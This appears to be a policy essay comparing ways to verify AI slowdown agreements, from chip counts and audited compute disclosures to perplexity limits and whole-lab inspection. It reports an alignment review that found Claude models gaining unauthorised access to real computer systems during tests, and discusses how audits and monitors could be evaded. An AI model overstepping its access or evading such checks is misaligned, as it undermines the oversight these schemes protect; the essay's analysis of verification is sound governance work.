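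The draft also weakens interviews by letting the researcher's home state supervise them to prevent misconduct. A witness is unlikely to confess to a secret state project in front of an official of that state, and asylum helps only witnesses who can leave the country.

Nuclear inspections provide the best evidence that intelligence can detect violations. Satellite images and documents from member states helped the International Atomic Energy Agency investigate Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and intelligence led it to demand a special inspection of undeclared plutonium production in North Korea. In both cases the intelligence concerned physical material and the plants that made it. Research on a banned algorithm needs neither, so these cases are stronger evidence that intelligence can find hidden data centres than that it can find hidden research.

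The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, is a closer match because it dealt with knowledge. It gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not help other countries build weapons. A similar body could employ AI researchers who lost their jobs because of a treaty. However, the centre was not designed to expose a project that the scientists' own government wanted to hide.

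A suspicion could lead to a challenge inspection, but the draft requires the consensus of its Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. After approval, the state would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. This might stop someone from removing servers but would be less useful against a team that could delete its files.

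All these methods depend on people doing the research. When Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025, AI systems did not obviously seem able to contribute much to it. A year later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described AI systems as increasingly building their own successors. A secret project may therefore need fewer people, which leaves fewer potential witnesses. But AI agents need chips to run, and at a monitored site they leave records that a verifier can search.

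### Can AI programs screen the records?

Inspectors could not read all the code and data that a large company produces. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that they start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether those jobs are capabilities research. An AI program could do much of the reading inside a sealed facility and release only a verdict. Both sides would first have to agree on the program and its instructions, and each might fear that the other had trained it to overlook certain work.

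No one knows how accurate such a program is on disguised research. Anthropic's search for a different kind of problem, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), gives some idea of the scale. The company looked for tests in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The AI agent that helped select the transcripts had missed some that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth incident.

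Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9 per cent) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

Four incidents are too few to establish an error rate. If a search missed half of all such incidents, it would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. False alarms could be a bigger burden, because if the second stage wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have to read 9,200. Internet access also leaves recognisable signs, but forbidden research can look much like permitted research, especially if the developer disguises it.

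### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Three proposals published in November 2026 would have companies limit or disclose the share of their compute that goes into making AI more capable, so that no one has to judge every research project. Their purpose is "pacing", or deliberately delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of ability. Under verified compute allocation disclosures, companies would regularly report how they use their chips, and outside auditors would check the reports.

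Lifland argues that nearly every pacing rule short of switching off the chips needs such disclosures, because a company could otherwise break the rule on chips that nobody monitors. An auditor would have to establish that the company allocates its visible compute as claimed and has no other compute. Treaty inspectors face the same tasks, although an auditor of an American company can expect help from the courts.

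The fullest design comes from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It has four steps:

1. The company logs every workload, with the chips and hours it used and who started it. For research jobs, the log includes the code and datasets. For AI agents, it records which research jobs they launched.
2. AI programs and human reviewers classify each workload. The company converts different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of its compute was idle.
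3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with a list of unresolved discrepancies and an estimate of the error.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The table shows an invented disclosure and how it would change under a pacing rule.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and training | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% | 1% |
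| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count towards a cap on capabilities compute. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They published the plan quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

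### What counts as capabilities research?

Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes training better models, experimenting on algorithms, generating or filtering data, and running AI agents that help with any of these. They admit that the definition has many unclear cases. They mainly want to prevent a company from making large gains in capability with compute labelled as something else.

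*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for a definition. First, limiting the activities it covers should slow AI progress considerably. Second, this should remain true even if companies rename or adjust their work to escape the limit. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

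Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three, but it would give companies no reason to move compute into safety research or customer service. Westover and Sheffield therefore exclude some narrow safety and product work, and they would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting (2025)* describes the same tension in counting the compute behind a single model, where the rules should be hard to game but should not discourage companies from managing risks.

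Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for a cap on a company's total research, since most frontier experiments need many chips. But it means disclosures could not enforce the draft treaty's research ban, which covers important discoveries however little compute they took.

### Loopholes and the 6 per cent error

Dean and Larsen list seven kinds of attack on their own scheme. Five concern the logging of workloads. The other two are having research done on compute outside the company and labeling capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen worry most about these two because staff under pressure to meet a target can gradually stretch the categories without deliberately lying. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or staff could deceive the executives.

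Publishing descriptions of a random sample of projects would make mislabelling riskier. Dean and Larsen suggest sampling about 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10 per cent of the compute in that category were mislabelled, the sample would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. At 2 per cent, the chance would fall to about 45 per cent. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

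The log would include the text of customers' conversations, except for customers who had chosen to have nothing stored. An auditor would know how much compute those customers used but not what they used it for, which makes it harder to rule out that an outside firm is doing research for the company.

Dean and Larsen consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent even under significant pressure, but a trial with a company that was trying to cheat could produce a different figure.

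An error of that size would matter more under a tight cap. If the error is 6 per cent of all a company's compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capabilities could really be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the cap allows. That would still be far below the 66 per cent in the example without pacing. A check with that margin of error would be useless for policing single training runs under the draft treaty, because 6 per cent of a fleet of 500,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a day.

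Work on parts of the system has begun. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own compute allocation and plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* proposes a scale of assurance levels that would define what auditors can and cannot conclude from each audit, and it calls for rapidly increasing the number of qualified auditors.

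Other rules would require less classification. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests requiring companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers. It also considers letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Neither rule fully solves the problem. A customer could generate training data and send it back to the company under the first rule, and an auditor would have to decide which of a model's tasks count as AI research under the second. IFP would first specify which automated research activities pose severe risks, and shift resources away from them only after AI crossed a set threshold.

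### Publishing the research instead

The August proposal would also avoid the need to separate safety research from capabilities research. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find that separation very difficult, because most projects mix the two and the company knows far more than the regulator. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work.

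However, companies would keep their most advanced code out of experiments they had to publish, which could make the safety research less useful. The proposal would therefore allow some exceptions and start with about 5 per cent of compute, a share small enough to tolerate even if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the source of Plan A, goes much further and would make all AI research public. The draft treaty, by contrast, forbids anyone to publish banned research. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that under Plan A, everyone can see almost anything one AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs. Model weights and customer data would stay protected. If one country disliked another's work, the two would discuss it and might agree to ban it.

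If the research were open, checking declared work would not require sealed facilities or yes-or-no answers. Outsiders could see whether a company was following a rule, and researchers at rival companies would have the expertise and the motive to report a breach. Rules could also be less precise, because experts could object to work that broke the spirit of a rule without breaking its letter.

Cotra's argument draws on experience at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to send companies specific questions and justify each one in advance. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove whatever they chose. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the material. Under these conditions, an outside evaluator has little chance of discovering a danger it did not already know to ask about.

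Under such a system, according to the post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's blog, the world's most valuable companies would lose most of their trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Cotra expects governments will probably have to settle for a more limited system of outside audits, but thinks these audits could still achieve a great deal.

The research group Forethought objects to Plan A for a different reason. *Forethought's Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the plan pauses software progress while the world builds far more computing power, so an intelligence explosion would be much faster if the deal collapsed. Publishing research could add to this danger, because every country would then have the same advanced algorithms to run on the new chips.

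Publication also cannot reveal research that a state keeps secret, and it would help anyone doing such research, because a project with hidden chips could copy every advance that the open laboratories published.

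## What does verification expose the inspected party to?

Any check requires an operator to reveal something deliberately, even if only a yes or no. The people and equipment used in the check could also expose secrets the operator did not agree to share. A doubtful result could lead inspectors to demand far more access than the rule first required.

### A rival's device inside the data centre

Baker and colleagues warn that network taps and sensors could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. How much a device could expose depends on where it is installed. A tap at the site boundary has access to users' requests and the model's answers, while a computer that replays training has access to weights, code and data. Stolen information could leave through the device's permitted messages or a side channel such as radio or sound, or an inspector could smuggle it out.

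The operator checks a copy of every permitted message, but the copy might not reveal information hidden in the exact timing or wavelength of the light in a fibre. The operator can therefore pass the signal through its own relay, which converts the light to electricity and back and resends the data at times the operator chooses. The verifier gets a copy of the relay's output, so it can tell whether the operator has changed anything.

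The one-way link for the verifier's questions can have a laser at the verifier's end and only a light detector at the other. Baker and colleagues would also often keep the devices off the internet. This makes spying harder and stops the verifier from sending a command to many devices at once, which could help it sabotage a whole site.

If someone deliberately makes the verifier's computer fail, the failure itself gives the verifier one bit of information. The two sides can agree in advance how many faults to tolerate before suspecting that someone is causing them.

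Side channels need physical barriers. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) studies the opposite threat, an operator that smuggles data past the verifier's taps, but the same physics applies to a spy's device. The most information that a channel can carry is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies available, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. A metal enclosure reduces S, and a jammer increases N. To limit a one-gigahertz-wide channel to 1,000 bits per second, the defender must keep the signal power below about a millionth of the noise power. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, but a data centre's enclosure would need openings for cables, air and cooling water.

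MIRI estimates that the verification parts for eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, at most about 0.5 per cent of the racks' price. The estimate comes from three weeks of research without a prototype, and it leaves out guards and inspections. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden hardware could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment.

Some of these defences would also worry the operator. In MIRI's example, one of the verifier's radio antennas is pointed at the racks to catch hidden transmissions. A spy could use the same antenna to eavesdrop on the chips, so the operator would need to control its output as strictly as the output of a tap.

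As in nuclear inspections, the operator's staff would accompany inspectors everywhere, check that nobody leaves with a storage device, and make sure that screens show only what they should. Inspectors from different backgrounds could watch each other. Someone could still bribe a guard, but Baker and colleagues point out that companies already take that risk when they keep secrets in their own data centres.

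### Which secrets a leakage limit protects

No barrier stops every leak, so designers try to limit how fast information leaks. The time a secret takes to leak is its size in bits divided by the leak rate. For example, a four-kilobyte description of an algorithm (32,000 bits) would leak in 32 seconds at 1,000 bits per second.

The table applies the same division to other secrets and slower leaks. The last column is for a spy who controls one yes-or-no answer a day.

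| Secret | Size | At 1,000 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 1 bit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.3 seconds | 4 minutes | 8 months |
| Description of an algorithm | 4 KB | 32 seconds | 9 hours | 88 years |
| Prompt of 100,000 tokens | 200 KB | 27 minutes | 19 days | 4,400 years |
| Trillion-parameter model | 1 TB | 250 years | 250,000 years | 22 billion years |

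A limit of 1,000 bits per second therefore protects weights and large datasets, but not algorithms, encryption keys or single conversations. A stolen key could do more damage than its size suggests, because it might unlock encrypted data that a spy had already copied.

The right limit on leakage depends on what a leak could achieve. MIRI would tolerate a few thousand bits per second around ordinary AI servers, because an operator would need more than three years to smuggle out a 70-billion-parameter model at 5,000 bits per second. Even a few bits could matter in a facility where the verifier's computers examine secret code. Such a facility might need only three racks, which would make much stricter shielding affordable.

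This makes bans on training methods especially risky for a developer, because the verifier's equipment has to read the algorithm to check for a forbidden method, and a rate limit protects the algorithm poorly. Counting chips doesn't require the equipment to handle any of the secrets in the table.

### Why rivals struggle to trust the same electronics

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they confirm that an object is a real warhead. A warhead's essential features are its mix of isotopes and the dimensions of the hollow sphere that holds them, and every nuclear state keeps both top secret. I-Connect007's *For Nuclear Weapons Reduction, a Way to Verify Without Revealing* explains that measuring the object's radiation isn't enough, because a fake made of other materials could give off the same radiation. A more powerful probe could reveal the isotopes and the shape, but an inspector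 who saw the results would learn the design.

An information barrier is meant to prevent this. It sits between the detector and the inspector, processes the secret measurement, and shows only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The warhead's owner may fear that the device secretly stores the measurement, while the inspector may fear that it shows green whatever it measures. If either side has the device to itself for long enough, the other can suspect tampering. This is a large part of why decades of research have produced only very simple electronics that both sides might trust.

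Testing can't fully remove the suspicion. Most evaluations check whether a product does what it should, not whether it also does something else. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe searching for such hidden functions as "tantamount to proving a negative". Rice's theorem also shows that no automatic procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a particular behaviour. Any practical test will therefore miss some bad programs, reject some good ones or sometimes fail to reach an answer.

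Engineers can reduce the problem by making a device simple enough to check completely. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same published design, watch the devices being made, scan them and take apart a random sample. They expect this to be much harder for the computers that analyse the data than for the sensors that collect it.

Gloria Z, who wrote about trusted execution environments (secure areas of processors) during a fellowship at MIRI, thinks their biggest problem is that the hardware is hard to audit. Several projects now publish designs for security chips, and some of these chips are in commercial products such as Chromebooks. But outsiders still see little of how manufacturers make and deliver the chips.

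Some researchers working on warhead verification would rather protect the secret with physics than with electronics, because an attacker can't hack a physical process. AI verifiers can only partly copy this approach. Shielding and one-way links physically restrict how much data leaves a building, but a radiation detector or power meter can't establish whether a program uses a forbidden method, so a computer or a person still has to examine the program.

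### Users' data and the US Constitution

A company can't keep a promise to store no prompts if a rule requires it to save them for later checks. Baker and colleagues suggest letting small customers vouch for their own data, because a large violation would then require an implausible number of customers to collude. But a small customer might not notice if the company used a smaller model than it declared, which would free computing power for undeclared work.

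If the company stores only a random sample of prompts, the verifier could use the prompts' hashes to choose which ones. But if the company learned of the choice while still processing requests, it might change its behaviour to manipulate the sample.

Even if a system never reveals prompts, Gloria Z warns, the timing and volume of traffic can be enough to identify a user. Gloria Z regards the loss of personal privacy in the name of AI governance as one of the worst possible failures, and would have auditors check the software instead of the conversations. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could show that every request passes through the required safety filters without revealing the requests to the auditor. The same method could help show that a government isn't using AI for mass surveillance.

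American law may also restrict what a verifier can demand. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) considers a possible US requirement that cloud companies report on their customers' AI training. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but Lu argues that it probably doesn't protect records of how much computing power a customer bought and used. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that callers have no such protection for the numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the telephone company. Lu thinks encrypted models and training data have a stronger claim to protection, because the customer has deliberately hidden them.

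The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a company that searches for its own reasons, but it does apply when the company acts as the government's agent. Several appeals courts have held that internet companies were not government agents when they searched for child abuse images, because the law required them to report what they found but not to search. A law that made cloud companies search their customers' training data would be harder to defend.

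American appeals courts disagree on whether officials may open a file without a warrant when software has flagged it but no employee has looked at it. The same dispute could arise if an AI program screening records flagged a training run as forbidden research.

Lu also discusses the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people or companies to speak. Courts would probably accept a duty to report facts, such as when a training run took place and how much computation it used. They might object to a duty to judge whether a model could be used maliciously, because companies often can't know. Lu argues that forcing a company to write software that breaks its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted its help unlocking an iPhone, but the FBI unlocked the phone another way before the courts settled the question.

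Courts have not yet tested Lu's legal arguments. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a constitutional right to privacy, but Lu thinks later Supreme Court decisions support the opposite view. If Lu is right, a duty to report chip use would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge than a duty to inspect data. Lu recommends limiting reports to objective measures of compute or using technology that reveals only whether the customer complies. Regulators would then receive less information, which may make the scheme less useful to them.

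### The power to switch chips off

Some proposed equipment would enforce a rule as well as check it. A chip could block forbidden work, or slow down unless it regularly received a digitally signed licence. The body that issued the licences could then disable a country's AI chips for reasons unrelated to the agreement, such as a trade dispute or a war. A government with the same power at home could use it against companies it disliked.

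Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If both the United States and China had to agree, neither could disable the other's chips alone, but each could also block action against its own violations.

Another option would let the verifier see every licence without being able to refuse one. A small, known group of the operator's own chips would issue the licences, and the verifier would monitor all communication with them. The operator could keep spare licensing chips in secure places in case of sabotage. The verifier would lose automatic enforcement but could still learn which chips were running.

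A high threshold would also reduce the potential for abuse, because the verifier could ignore consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s. At that ratio, about 50 gaming cards would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. If the limit covered such cards, enforcing it could mean monitoring small businesses and hobbyists.

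### When errors look like cheating

Random hardware errors are the easiest innocent cause of a failed check to rule out, because repeating the calculation should remove them. They are also rare. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found roughly one to thirty random memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. If each chip counts as one device, a site with 200,000 chips would have between one error a week and one every seven months, and the verifier would see only those that fell within its small sample.

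Software bugs are harder to distinguish from false declarations, because both can produce the same mismatch every time, but the frequency of mismatches can help tell them apart. If a verifier replays 3,200 requests a day and a bug affects one honest request in 100,000, an honest site would fail a check about once a month. A site that also misreported 0.1 per cent of its requests would fail about three checks a day.

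But a site that misreported only one request in 100,000 would fail about 23 checks a year instead of 12, which both sides could blame on unreliable software. At that rate, a fleet that handles 17 billion requests a day would still produce 170,000 false reports daily.

Even clear evidence of a violation may not show who was responsible. A customer could have deceived a cloud company, or the company could have helped, perhaps on its government's orders. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations, since they should usually notice a violation before an international verifier does. Not reporting one would then suggest they were involved. This inference is weak when a cloud company has built its service so that it can't see its customers' data.

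Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly intrusive responses to an unclear finding:

| Response | What the verifier does | What the operator reveals or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Asks for an explanation | A few more details |
| Focused investigation | Takes more samples, runs new tests or interviews more staff | More secret data passes through the verifier's equipment |
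| Longer test results | Asks for more than a yes or a no | Possibly enough information to reveal an algorithm |
| Human inspection | Has people examine the declarations, first the operator's staff and eventually the verifier's | Possibly the code itself |
| Pause | Demands that some or all of the chips stop during the investigation | The chips' output |

Pausing 200,000 chips would cost about $10 million a day at $2 an hour for each H100, a price that Baker and colleagues use elsewhere. The other parties could also impose part of a penalty while doubt remained, so that a state couldn't profit from a series of small, ambiguous violations.

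These steps can make a coarse rule as intrusive as a fine-grained ban. Suppose an operator under a FLOP cap declares training runs that account for 30 per cent of its chips' capacity, but power readings suggest 40 per cent. The operator says its software wastes power. The verifier repeats part of the work, but the result is inconclusive. It then asks to examine the training code, the same secret that checking a ban on particular methods would expose.

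A chip count can also lead to wider searches. If 500 chips are missing, inspectors may ask to search other buildings, including military ones. The inspecting state could exaggerate its doubts in order to spy, and an inspected state that is cheating could call every request spying. The parties can make both tactics harder by agreeing beforehand what evidence justifies each step, who may see the results and when an investigation must end.

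## Should an agreement begin with coarse limits or fine-grained rules?

The main argument for starting with coarse limits is that inspectors could usually verify a limit on chips just by counting them, although an unclear result can lead them to read code as well. The main objection is that coarse limits may restrict the wrong thing. Figures that AI companies published in late 2026 suggest that training computation has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. These figures weaken the case for high compute caps the most. They barely affect the case for an inventory of chips, which nearly every proposal needs, whether its rules are coarse or fine-grained.

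### The case for starting coarse

Governments could begin counting chips soon, since inspections and cameras need no new technology and a count exposes no weights, code or prompts. Breaches are also easy to recognise. If inspectors find 5,000 undeclared H100s in a warehouse, the owner has broken the rule whatever the chips were doing. Under a ban on capabilities research, by contrast, a company and its auditor could argue for months over whether a project is covered.

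Scher and colleagues want a low limit early because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will become dangerous. Once a developer has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, a limit on training comes too late. The verifier then has to control inference as well, which requires more intrusive checks. Delay also increases the number of chips the verifier has to find and gives states time to build secret data centres.

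Part of this argument is out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote the draft treaty in late 2025, and it leaves existing models in use. By August 2026, AI Frontiers could cite months of cybersecurity scares, as well as loss-of-control incidents at AI companies. A training cap that began now would still allow the use of models more capable than any that existed when the treaty was drafted.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt their whole treaty at once. Their plan starts with transparency and confidence-building measures, as arms control often has, and adds restrictions as political support grows. Eventually the restrictions would have to cover every country. In 2025 they estimated that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

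Current technology also favours starting with coarse limits. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) writes as a non-expert that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better verification tools would let the data centres turn back on. On this view, finer verification is valuable mainly because it lets people keep more of the benefits of AI.

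Leaving the chips in place also carries a risk, because a state that quit the agreement openly could start a forbidden run almost at once. Scher and colleagues think a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties instead dismantled the chips and their supply chain. Their draft agreement leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using existing AI.

### Does computation still track danger?

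A compute cap assumes that dangerous models need a lot of training computation. Better algorithms weaken that assumption every year. At the rate in the 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues use, a factor of three a year, a run at the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would match one of today's 10^26 runs after

ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

Newer evidence points the same way, though less directly. According to figures that Anthropic published in December, as relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and many took considerably less. A commenter on the same forum replied that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

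Even with that qualification, the figures show why a ceiling is hard to choose. Compute accounting works best for high ceilings, but a ceiling of 10^26 would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier. A ceiling of 10^24 would have stopped any model that exceeded it, but the verifier would need to know far more precisely what the chips were doing.

backslashN thinks the figures are bad news for most agreements that depend on verifying compute, and especially for Plan A, which would publish new algorithms on the assumption that only monitored data centres could make full use of them. The estimates of hidden chips show why. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days. A single hidden site with 10,000 would need nine and a half months. The first figure flatters the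 cheat, because chips scattered over 150 or more sites would train much less efficiently than chips in one place. Still, a secret project with access to published algorithms could probably reproduce a model of the 2026 frontier, so Plan A's safety margin depends on how much further the dangerous models lie.

OpenAI's figures concern a different weakness of compute caps. In November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, showed how well OpenAI's successive models predict text after pre-training, before any post-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same, although nearly three years separate them. OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came almost entirely from post-training and models that reason at length before answering. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.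 However, OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of unseen text, and one critic suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact.

A training cap can cover reinforcement learning if it counts all the computation, but it does not limit how long a finished model may work on a question. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of increased inference depend on what developers use it for. A training cap does not cover extra inference used to give customers better answers. A treaty could count inference used within a training programme, for example to generate data for the next model, provided the verifier can distinguish it from ordinary service. Distillation leaves a similar gap when a rule counts only the smaller model's training.

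Compute caps also stop harmless large runs. A treaty can grant exceptions, but having to check them removes much of the advantage of a coarse rule.

### Lower caps, moving caps and perplexity

One reply is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years and 1.2 × 10^22 after four, almost the level below which the draft treaty requires no approval. Lowering the cap would therefore work for only a few years. Scher and colleagues concede that, at this rate of progress, only a draconian verification regime could last longer. For this reason their treaty also includes a research ban, though that is the part a verifier is least able to check.

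Another option is to revise the cap according to what models can do. Pachocki proposes "common limits" of this kind. Developers would agree not to pass a given level of perplexity, along with other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Its logarithm is the model's average loss per token:

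log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave each token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.7 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models reach roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know which capabilities those will be.

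One large advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute cap is that a developer couldn't get around it with a better pre-training algorithm, because the algorithm would lower the model's perplexity. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers a perplexity limit for this reason, because efficiency gains seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. Dividing by characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026),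 in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of test texts.

They worry more about cheating. A developer could train a very capable model that never produces the letter Z, which would give it infinite perplexity on ordinary text and let it pass any perplexity limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training algorithms and data, and perhaps briefly retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. Enforcing a perplexity limit therefore takes nearly as much access as enforcing a ban on particular methods, even though the limit looks coarse because it is a single number.

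The limit also does not cover reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but warns that a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training could turn an existing pre-trained model into a superhuman AI researcher. They support the limit anyway, as a first standard that companies could amend. They also note that almost every slowdown builds up potential progress that companies could release later. For instance, a perplexity limit leaves algorithms unused, and a cap on research compute leaves chips that a company could switch back to research.

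### The case for starting with fine-grained rules

AI Frontiers makes the most direct case for regulating the dangerous activities themselves. It proposes whole-lab inspection, in which inspectors from the US and China would each work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could question staff, examine hardware, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but couldn't change anything. Much of the evidence already exists, because most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes.

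With this access, inspectors could enforce rules more specific than a compute cap. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or stop agents from starting training runs. They could measure how much a model's abilities grew during post-training and block its release if the increase was too large. Safety training and narrow work in medicine could continue.

One objection to fine-grained rules is that inspectors would learn almost all of a developer's training secrets. AI Frontiers argues that rival states can already steal most of them, because researchers move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal channels, and spies can bribe staff or break into networks. If inspection adds little to what a rival knows, secrecy is a weak reason to prefer coarse limits.

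That reply probably goes too far. An inspector would get organised access to everything, not just the fragments a spy takes some risk to obtain. Inspection could also reveal how to do damage. AI Frontiers lists poisoned training data and cyberattacks on chips among the ways a state could slow a rival that refused inspection, and someone who had spent months reading the rival's logs would be better at both. The weapons inspections in Iraq had the same problem.

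AI Frontiers also compares its plan to the inspections in which Russia and the United States counted warheads at each other's bases. That precedent better supports counting chips, because a warhead count reveals little about how to build a warhead, whereas a work log at an AI company may contain the design.

Whole-lab inspection also can't work by itself, because inspectors inside known companies would learn nothing about a secret laboratory elsewhere. AI Frontiers therefore proposes that governments audit chip makers, compare production with declared chips and check satellite images. This means its fine-grained rules depend on the same chip inventory as a coarse limit.

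### The proposals as packages

Plan A combines coarse and fine rules in sequence. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then locate existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that both sides audit. At first, monitored chips only run approved models. In the early 2030s, companies resume training under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AI systems are about as capable as the most gifted people, and spend roughly ten years using those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend.

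The plan sets a moving ceiling on AI capability, partly because its designers expect an indefinite halt to collapse. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, which Russia and the United States let expire in 2026 after its suspension in 2023, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A moving ceiling gives both sides something to gain by staying in the agreement. But because it limits capability, the later stages require much finer checks than the first.

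Harack and colleagues examine what equipment verification would need. Even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, they find that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances. Existing hardware would be enough for some agreements. Others would need major investment in special-purpose verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified.

Dean and Larsen propose the 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities research as a domestic first step. It might gain a year, which they expect to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that year to set up either Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

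| Proposal | Rule | Verification | Access needed | Readiness | Cost to legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10^24 FLOP, approval needed above 10^22, restricted research | Chip register, inspections, interviews | Data centres, researchers, and the code of medium-sized runs | Inspections almost ready; research ban hard to check | No new large models, though existing ones stay in use |
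| Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it | No training at first, then a rising ceiling on capability | Chips in jointly audited sites | Network traffic and samples of work at first, nearly all research later | One to two years | A halt to training, then a slower pace and few trade secrets |
| Harack and colleagues | Various rules on data-centre computation | Special hardware and a mutually verified data centre | Secret data, inside equipment that both sides have checked | About five years | Heavy spending on equipment |
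| AI Frontiers | Limits on AI agents' research and on post-training | Inspectors inside companies | Code, logs, messages and staff | No new technology needed | Trade secrets exposed to a rival state |
| Dean and Larsen | At most 15% of compute for capabilities research | Audited disclosures | Logs of all work, with code and datasets for research | Proposed for January 2027; strict auditing untested | Slower research, more compute for customers |
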